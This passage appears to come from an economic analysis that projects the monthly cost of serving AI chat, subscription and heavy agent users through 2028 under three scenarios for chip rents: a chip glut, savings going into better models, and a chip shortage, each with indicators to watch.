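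In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis gave a better argument for higher prices. It argued that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, customers will keep buying even if chip rents rise sharply, so it expected rents to keep rising. They did for most of the year. The November declines show that supply can catch up for a time even when customers find the tools valuable, but they do not refute the argument, because rents for the newest chips were still high.

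### Three scenarios for 2028

The scenarios below differ only in *d*. They all start from three monthly serving costs estimated earlier: 47 cents for someone who only chats, $8 for a typical subscriber to a $20 plan, and $250 for a programmer whose agents use $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices. Use grows 1.5-fold a year for the chat user, threefold for the subscriber and fivefold for the programmer. These growth rates are assumptions, although the last is close to Ord's estimate for tokens per task.

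**Monthly serving cost per person at the end of 2028**

| Scenario | Change in chip rents per year | Fall in chip time per token per year | *d* | Basic chat | $20 plan | Heavy agent use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip glut | −20% | 4-fold | 5 | $0.04 | $2.90 | $250 |
| Savings go into better models | None | 2.5-fold | 2.5 | $0.17 | $11.50 | $1,000 |
| Chip shortage | +30% | 2-fold | 1.5 | $0.45 | $30.40 | $2,640 |

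In a chip glut, companies can offer free chat with few advertisements and include much more use in a $20 plan. Heavy agent use costs the same as it does now, and a $200 plan still loses money on the programmer. This scenario is coming true if the rent actually paid for a B300 falls below $5 an hour by the end of 2027, about half its November 2026 level, and companies enlarge their allowances without raising prices.

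If the savings go into better models, the $20 price holds but the newest model costs extra. Companies charge most people who use agents heavily by the token, because few would pay a flat fee of more than $1,000 a month. This scenario is closest to what happened in 2026, when Anthropic left Fable 5 out of its $20 plan and OpenAI added Astra above Sol. The trend would be continuing if, through 2027, small models kept getting cheaper while flagship models stayed near $8 per million input tokens and were available on the $20 plans only for extra credits.

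A chip shortage would end the $20 plan in its present form. The company would have to raise the price, cut the allowance by at least a third, or move subscribers to smaller models. Basic chat would still cost less than 50 cents a month, so advertising could plausibly pay for it. The clearest warning would be rising prices at independent hosts of open-weight models. An unchanged model does not need more computing from one month to the next, so if the lowest price among reliable hosts rose for two quarters in a row on several such models, the most likely cause would be more expensive chip time. Subscriptions would come under pressure soon afterwards.
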